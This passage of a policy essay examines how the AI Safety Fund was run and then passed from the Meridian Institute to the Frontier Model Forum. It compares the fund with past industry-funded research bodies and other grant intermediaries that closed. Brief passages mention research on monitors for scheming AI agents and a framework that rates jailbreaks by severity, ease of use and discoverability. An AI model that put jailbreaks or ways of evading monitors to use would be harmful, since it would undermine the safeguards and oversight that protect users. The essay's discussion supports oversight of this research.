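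The Health Effects Institute (HEI) needed analysts whom neither side could dismiss, and its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how it looked for them. The board appointed a panel of nine experts and left out anyone who had worked on the two studies. If candidates had spoken publicly about the proposed limits, the board considered what they had said and in what tone, rather than rejecting them automatically. Thirteen teams then applied to do the reanalysis. The panel considered it a possible conflict of interest to have collaborated closely with the original researchers or to have written part of the EPA's own assessment of the science. It recommended a Canadian team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

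In March 1998 everyone involved signed a memorandum on the data. Krewski's team got access on condition that it kept the data in a secure computing facility and returned or disposed of its copies at the end. The original researchers kept ownership of their data, helped explain it and could publish comments on the outcome, but they did none of the reanalysis.

The team got almost the same answers. Harvard had reported a relative risk of death of 1.26, meaning 26% higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest, and Krewski's team calculated 1.28. For the Cancer Society's data, it got 1.18 instead of 1.17. It then tested the findings with other statistical models. The link between fine particles and deaths weakened when the models allowed for sulphur dioxide or for similarities between neighbouring cities, but it did not disappear. HEI published the report in July 2000 without letting its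 industry sponsors review the contents or putting it through the EPA's own review process.

So the car makers had helped pay for an organisation that confirmed the evidence for stricter pollution limits. But HEI also faced pressure from the EPA, which a failed replication would have embarrassed. Each sponsor had a reason to notice if HEI started to favour the other. The companies behind the AISF have no such reason when a result is bad for the whole industry.

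HEI depends on the balance between its sponsors, which can shift. The EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) gives the agency's contribution for 2015 to 2020 as $25 million. Its latest five-year award, from September 2025, is worth $15 million, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal spending. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for HEI's air pollution programme fell by almost half to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). The EPA still supplied more than half of HEI's income, but only because its contracts for energy research had more than doubled. The new award also lists "bringing back American auto jobs" among the goals it serves. A regulator's interests can change with the government, and a regulator that wants to help car makers is less of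 a counterweight to them.

HEI's public funding brought public scrutiny. Congress had its auditors at GAO examine the institute, and their report, *Air Quality Standards* (1986), covered its internal controls, the credibility of its research and whether it had reduced disputes. No public auditor has examined the AISF in this way.

An AI fund could copy most of HEI's rules fairly easily, but it would have more trouble copying the circumstances. Car makers had a legal duty to test their emissions, and a trusted institute could help them meet it, whereas the AISF rests on voluntary commitments. HEI's method is also slow. HEI received Harvard's request in April 1997, more than three years before the report came out, and few AI models stay in use that long.

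### Tobacco money on two tracks

Three American tobacco companies created the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988, when evidence about the dangers of second-hand smoke was becoming a serious problem for them. Much like an ordinary research funder, it invited proposals and had outside scientists review them. But it also had a category of "special-reviewed" projects, which company executives approved.

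Barnes and Bero (1996), in *Industry-Funded Research and Conflict-of-Interest*, compared the Center's peer-reviewed and special projects by subject, investigators' earlier ties to the industry, and whether the work supported the industry's position. Between 1989 and 1993 the Center awarded about $11.2 million to peer-reviewed projects and $4.0 million to special ones, so roughly a quarter of the money bypassed peer review. About 70% of the peer-reviewed projects studied pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the special projects studied tobacco smoke. The special projects were also more likely to support the industry's position and to go to investigators who had worked with the industry before.

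Barnes and Bero suggested that the companies used the special projects to produce data for lawsuits and hearings. The peer-reviewed projects may also have helped the companies by giving the Center a good reputation and drawing attention to other substances in the air.

The comparison doesn't prove that anybody falsified a result. A scientist who already believed that second-hand smoke was harmless could take the money and report that belief in good faith. Readers could not easily tell the two kinds of project apart, because the Center for Indoor Air Research funded both.

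Internal company documents later showed that industry lawyers had a large role in deciding what research to pursue, and that the companies paid independent organisations for work that would appear separate from the industry. A settlement with American states closed the Center in 1998.

One important difference between AI companies and tobacco companies is that the AISF, in its calls for proposals, asked directly for evidence that its funders' products could be dangerous, and the Virology Capabilities Test supplied some. Most of the money that tobacco companies awarded through peer review went to subjects that could not hurt them.

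The resemblance is structural, since the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) now runs the AISF and also pays for research outside it, including the laboratory study of beginners. There is no sign that it uses the other money for friendlier research, and the laboratory study had stronger safeguards than many academic experiments. But one programme's good reputation can lead people to trust another with looser rules. The FMF could guard against this by stating who chose each project it supports and how.

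### The football league's unpaid pledge

In 2012 the National Football League agreed to give $30 million to the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health for research on medical conditions that affect athletes. The foundation is a charity that raises private money for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The foundation dealt with the league and the NIH chose the studies, so the league had two organisations between itself and the researchers.

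The NFL's arrangement to fund research through the National Institutes of Health (NIH) broke down in 2015 over a $16 million study of brain disease at Boston University. The NFL backed out of paying after the NIH awarded the grant to a researcher who had criticised the league. The NIH funded the study itself.

Reporting by the sports network ESPN and an investigation in Congress made the dispute public. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Democratic Committee Investigation Finds NFL Improperly Attempted to Influence NIH* (2016) concluded that the league had improperly tried to influence the choice of grantee. It found that the NIH had protected its review process but the foundation had failed as an intermediary.

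The report came from the committee's minority party. The committee's Republican leaders questioned it and asked the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services to investigate, according to AAMC's *House Energy and Commerce Leaders Ask HHS IG to Investigate NFL-NIH Research* (2016). The league denied any improper influence. Its spokesman had said earlier that the league had no "veto power" over the grant money and that the NIH made all the funding decisions, according to HuffPost's *Bombshell Report*.

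The statement about the veto was probably true, but the league didn't need a veto because it hadn't handed over all of the $30 million it had pledged. It could let the NIH choose a study and then decline to pay for it. When the agreement expired in August 2017, about $16 million was still unspent, according to WGBH's *NFL, NIH End Partnership for Concussion Research With $16M Unspent* (2017).

The NIH said it would welcome a simple donation if the terms left it broad latitude over the research. The NFL instead found its own recipients after talking to experts. It announced $7.65 million for a concussion programme involving the Defense Department, another $7.65 million for an 18-site study of head injuries, and $2.25 million for the National Institute on Aging. These were respectable projects that already had federal funding, and the last gift came without restrictions. But the foundation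 had already been holding some of the money and redirected it at the league's request, so the donor could influence where money went even after the intermediary had received it.

The foundation was weak because an organisation that raises money has to stay on good terms with its donors, and it will find it hard to tell one of them to stop calling about a grant. The NIH could be firmer because it had a large budget of its own. Meridian had to both look after the funders and run the selection for the AISF, and the FMF does both now.

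The AISF was better protected than the NIH against funders withholding payment, because most of the coalition's money was apparently in Meridian Prime's account before the open calls began. But it had far less other money to draw on if a company managed to withdraw its share. Meridian Prime's unrestricted money would not have covered even the smallest grant in the biosecurity call.

### Facebook's missing data

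In the fourth case, eight foundations, including Hewlett, Knight and Sloan, agreed in 2018 to fund research on Facebook's effect on elections and democracy. The Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit that had supported academic work for almost a century, ran the grants. Facebook paid for none of them but was to supply the data, and an academic body called Social Science One was to help manage access.

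On paper, the researchers had strong protection from the company they were studying. An international group of reviewers chose the first grantees "without input from Facebook", according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019), and foundations funded the grants. But most of the work depended on a large dataset about web links that people had shared on Facebook, and the data didn't arrive.

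In August 2019 the foundations told the Council that the 83 scholars they were funding had only part of the data they had expected, and that some could not finish their projects. The foundations gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver the rest. Nelson (2019), in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, announced that the Council was immediately pausing all reviews and would pay current grantees in full, without asking for any money back, whether or not the data came. If Facebook missed the deadline, the Council would fund recently approved researchers who could manage with the data already available.

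Facebook missed the deadline. The foundations then decided not to extend their support, and the Hewlett Foundation said the original project would wind down by the end of 2019. In December Social Science One's European advisers wrote that they doubted other useful data would follow, since even the first set had not appeared. Data sharing began in February 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Unprecedented Facebook Data-Sharing Plan Takes Off After Privacy Delays* (2020), about six weeks after the original grant programme was due to close.

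Facebook may not have been obstructing the research. The data described what millions of people had read and shared, and Facebook had to solve real privacy problems before releasing it. The foundations themselves blamed technical and legal difficulties that nobody had fully understood at the start. But a grantee waiting for data can't tell whether a company is sincerely worried about privacy or wants to avoid scrutiny, since either may cause a delay.

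The funding arrangements worked well. The foundations withdrew from the programme without leaving current grantees unpaid, and they explained why in a public letter. The academics involved were less united. In a joint statement with Facebook, Social Science One thanked the foundations for their help over a "planned one year term" and said the work would continue.

Of the four cases, this one is the most worrying for AI safety research. AI companies control access to their models much as Facebook controlled access to its data, and an independent administrator can't grant access to either. The comparison is weaker for deployed models, which researchers can use as ordinary customers. There are also several leading AI developers, so a team that loses access to one model can still test others, though it can then say little about the model it lost. But researchers depend on AI companies for unreleased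 models, versions with fewer refusals and records of how people use AI about as much as researchers studying Facebook depended on it for data.

### What made the difference

| Case | Who chose the projects | What funders could still withhold | Funder with different interests | What researchers needed from the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | A committee independent of the sponsors | Renewal | The EPA | Money |
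| Tobacco, peer-reviewed track | Projects passed outside scientists' review | Later funding | None | Money |
| Tobacco, special track | Company executives | Later funding | None | Money |
| Football league and NIH | The NIH | More than half of the pledge | The NIH itself | Money |
| Social Science One | Reviewers convened by the Council | Later funding | Eight foundations | Data |
| AISF under Meridian | Unnamed evaluators | Later funding | Four philanthropic funders | Money and access to models |

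Independent reviewers took part in every case except the tobacco companies' special track, so their presence can't explain why the other arrangements turned out so differently. The tobacco case still gives the best evidence that independent reviewers matter, because the same companies funded both tracks through the same organisation in the same years. That rules out many other explanations, although the companies may have deliberately steered different subjects to each track. The AISF is hard to compare on this point because Meridian did not name its evaluators.

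Money paid in advance protects the grants it covers. The football league could walk away from a study because it still held much of the money it had pledged. The Facebook researchers, by contrast, kept their grants after their funders had lost patience. HEI is a partial exception. In June 2024 it had $6.4 million of grant costs that it had not yet billed, almost half of its total assets, so it evidently did a lot of work before the money for it arrived. HEI could manage this because it had several sponsors and multi-year commitments, but a sudden stop in federal payments would have hurt it badly.

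Public funders are useful here mainly because their interests differ from the companies'. The EPA wasn't neutral in the Six Cities dispute either, since its own reputation was at stake. The philanthropic funders in the AISF might play a similar role, but like the eight foundations that funded the Facebook research, they can't require a company to do anything.

The four disputes are well known, so they are better evidence of how shields fail than of how often they fail. The league's conduct became public because a prominent university, a large federal agency and ESPN were involved. Tobacco companies look especially bad partly because outsiders have read their files, and the European Environment Agency gives a similar explanation for why industry examples dominate the literature on manipulated research. An administrator that quietly dropped an awkward proposal would leave much less evidence.

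The AISF looks weakest in the last column of the table. Its grantees need both money and models from the same companies, a combination none of the older cases had. HEI faced a smaller version of the access problem with Harvard's data and settled it in a signed agreement before anyone knew the results. If an AI fund asks companies to promise access when they join, the promise should likewise be specific, naming the model version, the period and a date by which access must work.

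The intermediary could also start a project's timeline only after the researchers confirm that they have what they need. The Council named its first Facebook grantees in May 2019, and four months later the foundations were setting deadlines for data that those researchers had planned their work around. But in AI, a delay of a few months can leave a team testing a model that most users have stopped using.

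## The closure of the Meridian Institute and the transfer of its funds

Proposals for the AI Safety Fund's second round were due on 20 or 31 January 2025, depending on the call, and the winners got their grants about ten months later. During those months, the Meridian Institute announced its closure and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) took over the fund. The dates below come from the calls, the institute's closure notice, Meridian Prime's last tax return and FMF posts.

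| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 31 January | Proposals due | 0 |
| 12 May | The Meridian Institute announces its closure | 101 |
| 11 June | Meridian Prime sends the FMF $7 million | 131 |
| 13 June | The FMF gives its own address for questions about the fund | 133 |
| August | Meridian Prime sends the FMF about $550,000 more | 182–212 |
| 30 September | Meridian's target for finishing its wind-down | 242 |
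| November | The FMF makes 11 awards | 274–303 |
| 11 December | The FMF announces the awards | 314 |

The FMF's pages date Meridian's announcement to June, but the notice is dated May. The money was transferred in June, which may explain the mistake.

### A solvent fund in a failing organisation

The Meridian Institute blamed its closure on a decline in upcoming work and the funding climate for American non-profits. Kevin Cavanaugh, the board chair, said that recent policy changes had hurt an organisation already in poor financial condition, and that it was "out of runway". Cavanaugh didn't specify the policies, and the closure notice doesn't mention AI.

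Meridian's trouble evidently came from its other business. The AISF was too small to have caused or prevented it. Even at the hypothetical 8% fee used earlier, the fund would have provided only a little over 1% of Meridian's yearly income, based on its 2023 revenue.

The AISF itself had plenty of money. The funders' restrictions kept Meridian from spending it on other projects, and more than $7.5 million reached the FMF. But the restrictions did not help retain the staff who ran the fund.

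In its notice, Meridian asked for bridge funds and called unrestricted funding an important lifeline for organisations in its position. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is a good one, because funders who pay only for research rely on somebody else to keep the administrator open.

The board put Laurie Ristino, Meridian's general counsel, in charge of the wind-down, which was to take about four months. Most of the staff would lose their jobs. Meridian promised to move each organisation it served as fiscal sponsor to another sponsor. For its other initiatives, it promised only to explore transfers and to pursue them where they were feasible and good for its partners. The AISF was Meridian Prime's own programme, so it may have been covered only by the weaker promise, and its funders had good reason to act quickly.

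Most of the money moved quickly, leaving Meridian Prime 30 days after the announcement. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was much slower to explain the change. Its dated list of posts and reports, *Publications*, has no separate item about the takeover. An early public sign was an FMF post about biology research, which ended by giving an "aisf" email address at the FMF's domain for questions. The AI Safety Fund's website also carried a notice about the move. The original site no longer seems to be online, but in an unofficial copy the fund told applicants that the FMF would announce the results of the recent round.

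### Ten months for a one-year grant

No public document shows how much of the delay the transfer caused. Meridian had the last proposals for 101 days before it announced its closure, and the FMF had most of the money for at least 143 days before it made the awards. Some of that time would have been needed even without the transfer, because reviewing more than 100 technical proposals is slow.

As a rough comparison, Meridian's first round took about six months from the fund's launch, although that included finding its first reviewers and writing its first contracts. If the second round had also taken six months, applicants would have heard at the end of July, which would mean the closure delayed their decisions by three or four months. This is only a guess. The first round had no open competition, so the second might well have taken longer even without the closure.

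AI models kept improving in the meantime, according to figures that Chris Meserole, the FMF's executive director, gave a US House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). The leading models scored roughly 60% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, at the start of 2025 and around 80% a year later. Anthropic's Mythos model then reached 93%. It was also the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit security flaws.

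Suppose a team proposed a cybersecurity test in January 2025 and set the tasks just beyond the best models of that month. By the time the grant arrived, newer models might have passed it. The team could write harder tasks, but with the budget and timetable it had planned for the easier ones. Work on methods would have stayed useful for longer. For example, Apollo Research's project on monitors that catch scheming agents doesn't depend on models failing to reach a particular score.

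The wait was also easier for some applicants than others. FAR.AI, one of the 11 winners, obtained more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). An average second-round grant would be less than 2% of that. Universities pay their professors whether or not a grant arrives. An independent researcher with no other income can't wait ten months, and neither can a new non-profit with two months of savings. The FMF has not reported how many applicants withdrew or took other work, so it is unknown whether the delay changed who won.

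### The people who now oversee the fund

The Frontier Model Forum's staff run the AISF, and a board of company representatives oversees the Forum. The Forum listed six directors in its 2025 annual report.

| Company | Director | Job at the company | Did the company back the AISF in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of AWS Global AI/ML | No |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs | Yes |
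| Google DeepMind | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director of AI Policy and Governance | No |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy | Yes |

Judging by their titles, most of the six board members work on policy and none runs a research laboratory. That isn't unusual for the board of a research funder, and Meridian Prime's board was not made up of AI scientists either. But the strongest argument for the FMF is its technical knowledge, and since the board adds little of it, that knowledge must come from the FMF's staff and from engineers at the member companies.

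The directors may never look at individual grants, and the FMF doesn't appear to have said whether they vote on them. But their preferences can matter even if they don't vote, because the executive director who runs the FMF answers to them.

The FMF's purpose, by Meserole's account, is very different from the fund's. He told the subcommittee that he had joined because the world would need trusted channels for passing information about frontier AI from the industry to the public. The AISF was supposed to pay outsiders to find things out independently, including things the companies might not know or might not want to say. It is hard to see how the same small staff can stay close enough to the companies to pass on their information while keeping enough distance to fund people who check up on them.

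According to the annual report, the FMF's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A grantee who discovers a way around several companies' safeguards could therefore tell the FMF, which could alert all six members through an existing channel. This is a large advantage over Meridian, which had no such channel, if the flaw is dangerous.

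It could also give the companies months to prepare a reply before the public hears anything. Whether grantees' findings ever enter the channel is unknown, and outsiders would have trouble checking. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very little is public about how the members share information.

### The case for the Frontier Model Forum

The FMF was the easiest successor to arrange. It had worked with the fund from the start and had just paid for a laboratory study of its own. It also ran regular meetings where experts from inside and outside the companies discussed biological risks. Any other administrator would have had to learn the subject, much as Meridian did, while more than 100 applicants waited.

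The eight funders would also have had to agree on that administrator, and while they did, their money would have stayed with an organisation that was losing its finance staff. Somebody who cared only about getting grants to researchers might reasonably have chosen the FMF that week and worried about neutrality later.

In the notice on its website, the AI Safety Fund presented the FMF's closeness to AI developers as an advantage, but didn't acknowledge any tension with the independence from funders it had promised applicants.

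Urgency is a good reason for moving the money in June 2025 but a much weaker one for the arrangement that followed. The FMF could have held the money and asked a panel with no ties to its members to choose the grantees. The coalition could also have looked for a permanent administrator once the money was safe. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, for example, now manages a pooled fund on AI that the Packard Foundation supports. Eighteen months after the transfer, neither the FMF nor the funders have said publicly that they considered an alternative.

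After the second round, at most about $2.3 million was left, enough for four or five grants of average size, so a search for a replacement for the Meridian Institute would hardly be worthwhile now. The loss of a neutral administrator mattered most between June and November 2025, when the FMF held $7.5 million, about two and a half times its own operating revenue for the year, and more than 100 teams were waiting for an answer.

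### Who chose the grantees, and who agreed to the transfer

The Frontier Model Forum announced the second-round winners in December and credited "a rigorous review process", but it did not say whether the reviewers were Meridian's or its own.

The FMF probably did some of the selection itself, even if it started from Meridian's scores, though the timing is only weak evidence for this. If Meridian's reviewers had finished by 12 May, the winners then waited about six months for paperwork, which is a long time for signing 11 agreements. Such a delay is possible, because the FMF had to set itself up as a grantmaker for the fund and put its own name on every contract. The FMF could settle the matter by publishing the date of the final ranking and the names of those who approved it.

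Whoever chose the projects included at least two that could produce results unwelcome to an AI company. The University of Illinois is measuring the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer, and FAR.AI's project is titled "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models". Their selection is some evidence against the worst suspicion about the transfer, but the evidence would be stronger if outsiders could compare the winning proposals with the rejected ones.

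It is equally unclear whether the philanthropic funders consented. Meridian Prime could transfer their gifts without asking them, as long as it respected the restrictions and any terms in the gift agreements. The Meridian Institute promised to work with its philanthropic partners on the use of its remaining resources, but only in general terms that covered all its projects. Neither Meridian nor the FMF appears to have said whether the McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt and Tallinn approved the FMF as manager or only learned of the decision afterwards.

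None of the four philanthropists seems to have objected in public, and some or all of them may have proposed the transfer. Packard also helped pay for the laboratory study that the FMF supported, which suggests that it had no serious disagreement with the FMF. But the philanthropists had more to lose than the companies did, since they have no seat on the FMF's board. If they agreed to the transfer, even a one-sentence public statement saying so would have made the fund much more credible.

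Without an outside administrator, people have started to describe the AISF as the industry's own programme. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* treats it as one way the FMF's members work together. FAR.AI thanks "the AI Safety Fund (AISF) supported by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF)". In the opening of his 2026 testimony, Meserole listed more than $10 million for research and evaluations among the FMF's achievements without mentioning the foundations. These descriptions are understandable, and perhaps fair now that the FMF runs the fund. But they also mean the companies are losing some of what they wanted from an outside administrator, because readers who see the AISF as an industry programme will discount its results.

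### The fund in 2026

The AISF appears to have made no public grants in 2026. In August, the Frontier Model Forum's page about the fund still listed two rounds and no new call. As of September, the Forum's list of publications had 11 items from 2026, including six issue briefs and a technical report, but none was about the AISF.

Small edits to the Frontier Model Forum's page support the same conclusion. In an earlier version, the Forum wrote that support for the fund "comes from" its eight backers, that Meridian Prime administered it "independently", and that researchers interested in future rounds should fill in a form. The later version uses "has come from" and omits the form. A change of tense is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a fund that is spending its remaining money and is not expected to receive more.

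The FMF may have made grants without announcing them. It wants to spend the remaining money on what it calls urgent bottlenecks, and a funder that knows what work it wants can directly contact the team most likely to deliver it. That would be a sensible way to spend a couple of million dollars quickly. It would also return the fund to invited applicants, who would now be chosen by the companies' own association.

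What gets funded depends heavily on who decides what counts as a bottleneck. An AI company preparing to release a model might badly need a better test of whether the model can help with a cyberattack, and the public would benefit from that test too. The same company is unlikely to see an urgent need for a study of whether its safety policy affects its release dates. An outside administrator could have paid for such a study under the fund's broader original purpose, but the FMF is less likely to do so.

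The FMF's latest work brings it closer to the subjects its grantees study. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, published in late 2026, it proposed a way to rate jailbreaks, which are repeatable tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The framework combines four scores:

- how much capability the trick unlocks
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
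- how easily an attacker could use it
- how easily somebody could discover it

A common scale like this is useful because companies with limited staff should fix the worst weaknesses first. But the FMF now manages money for researchers who look for weaknesses in its members' models, and it also writes the scale for rating their severity. A grantee who thinks a jailbreak is serious may end up disputing its score with a company that helped design the scoring system. Outsiders can comment on the first version until 21 December 2026, and the FMF will review their comments in consultation with its members.

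### The Lacuna Fund went to the researchers' side

Meridian also ran the Lacuna Fund, another pooled fund for AI research, which later came under very different management from the AISF. The Lacuna Fund pays for datasets that help machine-learning systems work for people whom existing data leaves out, such as farmers in poor countries and speakers of languages with little written text online. The Rockefeller Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org and Canada's International Development Research Centre started it in 2020, according to Lacuna Fund (2025). Like the AISF, it combined a technology company's money with money from other funders.

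The Lacuna Fund notified its community that Meridian, its secretariat, was closing, and asked people to wait for updates. In July 2025, a group of institutions in Africa and Latin America took over the fund's leadership and management. The group includes the African Centre for Technology Studies, Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, two bodies connected with data science at the University of Pretoria, and Masakhane, which works on African languages.

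The AISF passed to an organisation that some of its funders control, and the Lacuna Fund passed to organisations that resemble its grantees. Both transfers happened within about three months of the same announcement, which makes it harder to argue that Meridian's collapse left the AISF's coalition no time to arrange anything but a transfer to the FMF. But the Lacuna Fund's transfer may have been easier. The fund had already paid for more than 75 datasets, and how much money it had left to transfer is not public. Its coalition also apparently didn't have 100 unanswered proposals.

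The Lacuna Fund's new managers aren't strictly neutral either. They do the kind of work that the fund paid for, so in a future round they could be judging their competitors or have reason to favour their own projects. Academic peer review has the same conflict of interest, and the usual remedies, such as making reviewers leave the room, work fairly well against it. They work less well for the AISF, because every member of the FMF's board would have to leave a discussion of a test covering all six companies' models.

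Dividing a fund among several institutions creates its own problems. Someone has to decide which institution answers an email. The Lacuna Fund also stopped updating its website before its successors had built a new one. At the time of the transfer, 44 of the datasets were available on the old site, which the Lacuna Fund promised to keep up until a replacement was ready so that people could still download the data.

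The AISF's grantees have had less help of this sort. The fund said it would publish their research on its website, which is apparently no longer online, and the FMF's page about the fund lists news posts but does not collect the results. To learn what the first 12 grants found, a reader has to search for each team's papers separately.

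## Other closures, and what a fund can settle in advance

Meridian closed because it ran out of money. Other grant intermediaries have closed because their managers wanted different work, because their donor went bankrupt, or because the charity that housed them shut down. One firm sold its business to its own clients. Grantees' losses depend largely on the cause, so a contract that protects them against one kind of closure may offer little protection against another.

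### The managers leave

The Long-Term Future Fund had made more than 820 grants and still had about $3.7 million and a queue of applicants when its managers decided to close it in 2026. Its departing lead, Caleb Parikh, explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that donors had trusted those particular managers to spend the money well, so the fund should end when they left.

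Parikh had several reasons for leaving. Few other funders supported AI safety in 2017, but many do now, and the managers had other projects that they thought would do more good. There was also legal friction, because some of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals, for-profit firms or work close to politics, which created extra work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity behind EA Funds. Over time Parikh began to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle. Parikh thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for CEA, but it means a legal host can influence which projects get money without refusing a grant.

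EA Funds wanted to keep making AI safety grants and could have given the Long-Term Future Fund's name to a new team. But Parikh argued that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team using the name would start with a reputation it hadn't earned. The fund's donors were paying for its managers' judgement, whereas an administrator like Meridian offers funders a set of procedures, which can in principle outlast the staff.

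The managers kept control of about three-quarters of the balance, roughly $2.8 million, for existing applicants and similar projects. They gave the rest, about $0.9 million, to the new Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Most of the $2.8 million was to go through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the S-process to divide money from several funders. Some of the managers planned to take part in that round, so the judgement donors had relied on would still inform the grants.

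But one of those managers, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, the platform waived its 3% platform fee and 2% evaluator fee, worth at most $140,000 on $2.8 million. A commenter under the announcement approved of the waiver but saw a larger conflict in the choice of grantees, since in such a small field many would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. That seems right, though it is easier to accept in a fund whose donors chose it for its managers' judgement than in one that advertises neutrality.

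The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team, whereas the old managers mostly did other work in the field and made grants on the side. Its remit is also narrower, covering biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. According to EA Funds, the new fund will typically make grants under $150,000, with very few above $300,000, and will publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why. Parikh is staying on as an adviser.

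These differences also affected Giving What We Can, which evaluates grantmakers and passes donors' money to those it trusts. Its Risks and Resilience Fund had relied since 2023 on two grantmakers, one of which was the Long-Term Future Fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can decided an evaluation of the old team was not enough to judge a fund with a new team and an altered scope. The organisation plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when there should be some grants to assess.

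The other grantmaker it had relied on, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, was closing too. Longview explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time, and that it is better at advising major donors. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022. As recently as November 2025, Longview was still inviting people to give in *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025). It reported that 2,171 donors had given about $690 each that year, for a total of $1.5 million, which one major donor could easily exceed.

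No grantee appears to have lost money in either closure. Both funds planned a final round of grants for late 2026. Longview stopped accepting new donations but said its final round would include any already in progress that arrived by 30 September. The closures mainly hurt later donors and applicants. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready to be evaluated, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Much of the money donated to the Risks and Resilience Fund from October 2026 will therefore be held until some time in 2027. Longview suggested that its former donors try the Risks and Resilience Fund, which had been passing some of its money to Longview.

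### The donor fails

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange Sam Bankman-Fried founded. It launched in February 2022 and by September had pledged more than $160 million to more than 110 non-profits, according to Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations*. In November FTX went bankrupt and the fund's whole team resigned. The team said in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

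The team may have chosen its grantees well, but that didn't help the ones who hadn't yet been paid. Until a donor has given a fund the money, the fund's promises are only as reliable as the donor.

Grantees who had received their money risked having to return it. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, the people who run its estate (the assets left for its creditors) can sometimes demand the return of money it gave away shortly before it failed, which is called a clawback. A researcher who received a year's salary in June and had spent half of it by November could owe all of it. The American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), citing Reuters, reported that some researchers at leading universities never got the funds they had been promised, while others tried to repay before anyone could order them to.

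The charity evaluator GiveWell received $1.5 million that had come from FTX through the New Venture Fund, an American fiscal sponsor. GiveWell sent the money to its recommended charities in May 2022, six months before FTX collapsed. The FTX estate later proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, and the settlement released the charities from any claim.

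GiveWell protected its grantees from a donor's bankruptcy, a kind of protection unrelated to research independence. It could do this because it had $625,000 to spare. Meridian Prime had about $121,000 in unrestricted assets, so it could not have done the same for the AISF's grantees.

Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, housed many of the best-known projects in effective altruism, including EA Funds. It paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to *EV updates*, all the money it paid was either FTX's own or came from donors who supported using it this way. A pooled fund would find this harder to arrange, because if one of eight funders went bankrupt after the pool had spent half its money, the other seven would want to know whose share was left.

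BERI, another fiscal sponsor, also returned all of its FTX money. A court-appointed examiner found that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing anyone, according to Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. That total probably includes Effective Ventures' payment, which would account for more than a third of it. The estate's lawyers reviewed a list of over 1,200 donations, starting with the largest, and concluded that the smallest weren't worth the cost of pursuing.

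Receiving money through an intermediary seems to have given grantees some protection from lawsuits. A commenter on *habryka's quick takes*, a forum thread, pointed to court papers on the American charity's settlement. According to those papers, suing many of the smaller groups the charity had passed money to would have been uneconomical, and those groups might have had extra defences. But many people with grants under $50,000 still got letters demanding repayment, and could not know whether they would be sued.

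The deadline for most claims passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Its passing did not protect grantees whom the estate had already sued or who had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand commented that the law there allows six years, but considered the danger more hypothetical than real. For a small grantee, two years of not knowing whether to keep the money in the bank may have been worse than the outcome.

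### The legal host closes

Open Collective Foundation was the fiscal sponsor of more than 600 small groups, which it called collectives. On 28 February 2024 it announced that it would dissolve at the end of the year. Strode (2024) explained in *ANNOUNCEMENT* that the foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to support the growth. In an email to its groups, the foundation added that it could not sustain both so many complex services and the fees it paid to Open Collective Inc., whose software it used.

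The groups had 16 days before the foundation stopped accepting donations. They could keep employees until the end of June, and they had to spend or transfer their remaining money by 30 September. Strode (2024), in *Dissolution Update For Collectives*, assured them that federal deposit insurance covered their money and that the balances on the website were accurate.

*An update from Open Collective Foundation's Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) acknowledged that many of the groups nevertheless ceased operations. A group with $20,000 in the bank still needs a charity to hold the money, and finding a new one takes time. The foundation had cut its staff on the day it told the groups it was closing, which left two people to handle all the exits. To move 600 groups by the end of September, they had to finish about four every working day, and one of them left in June.

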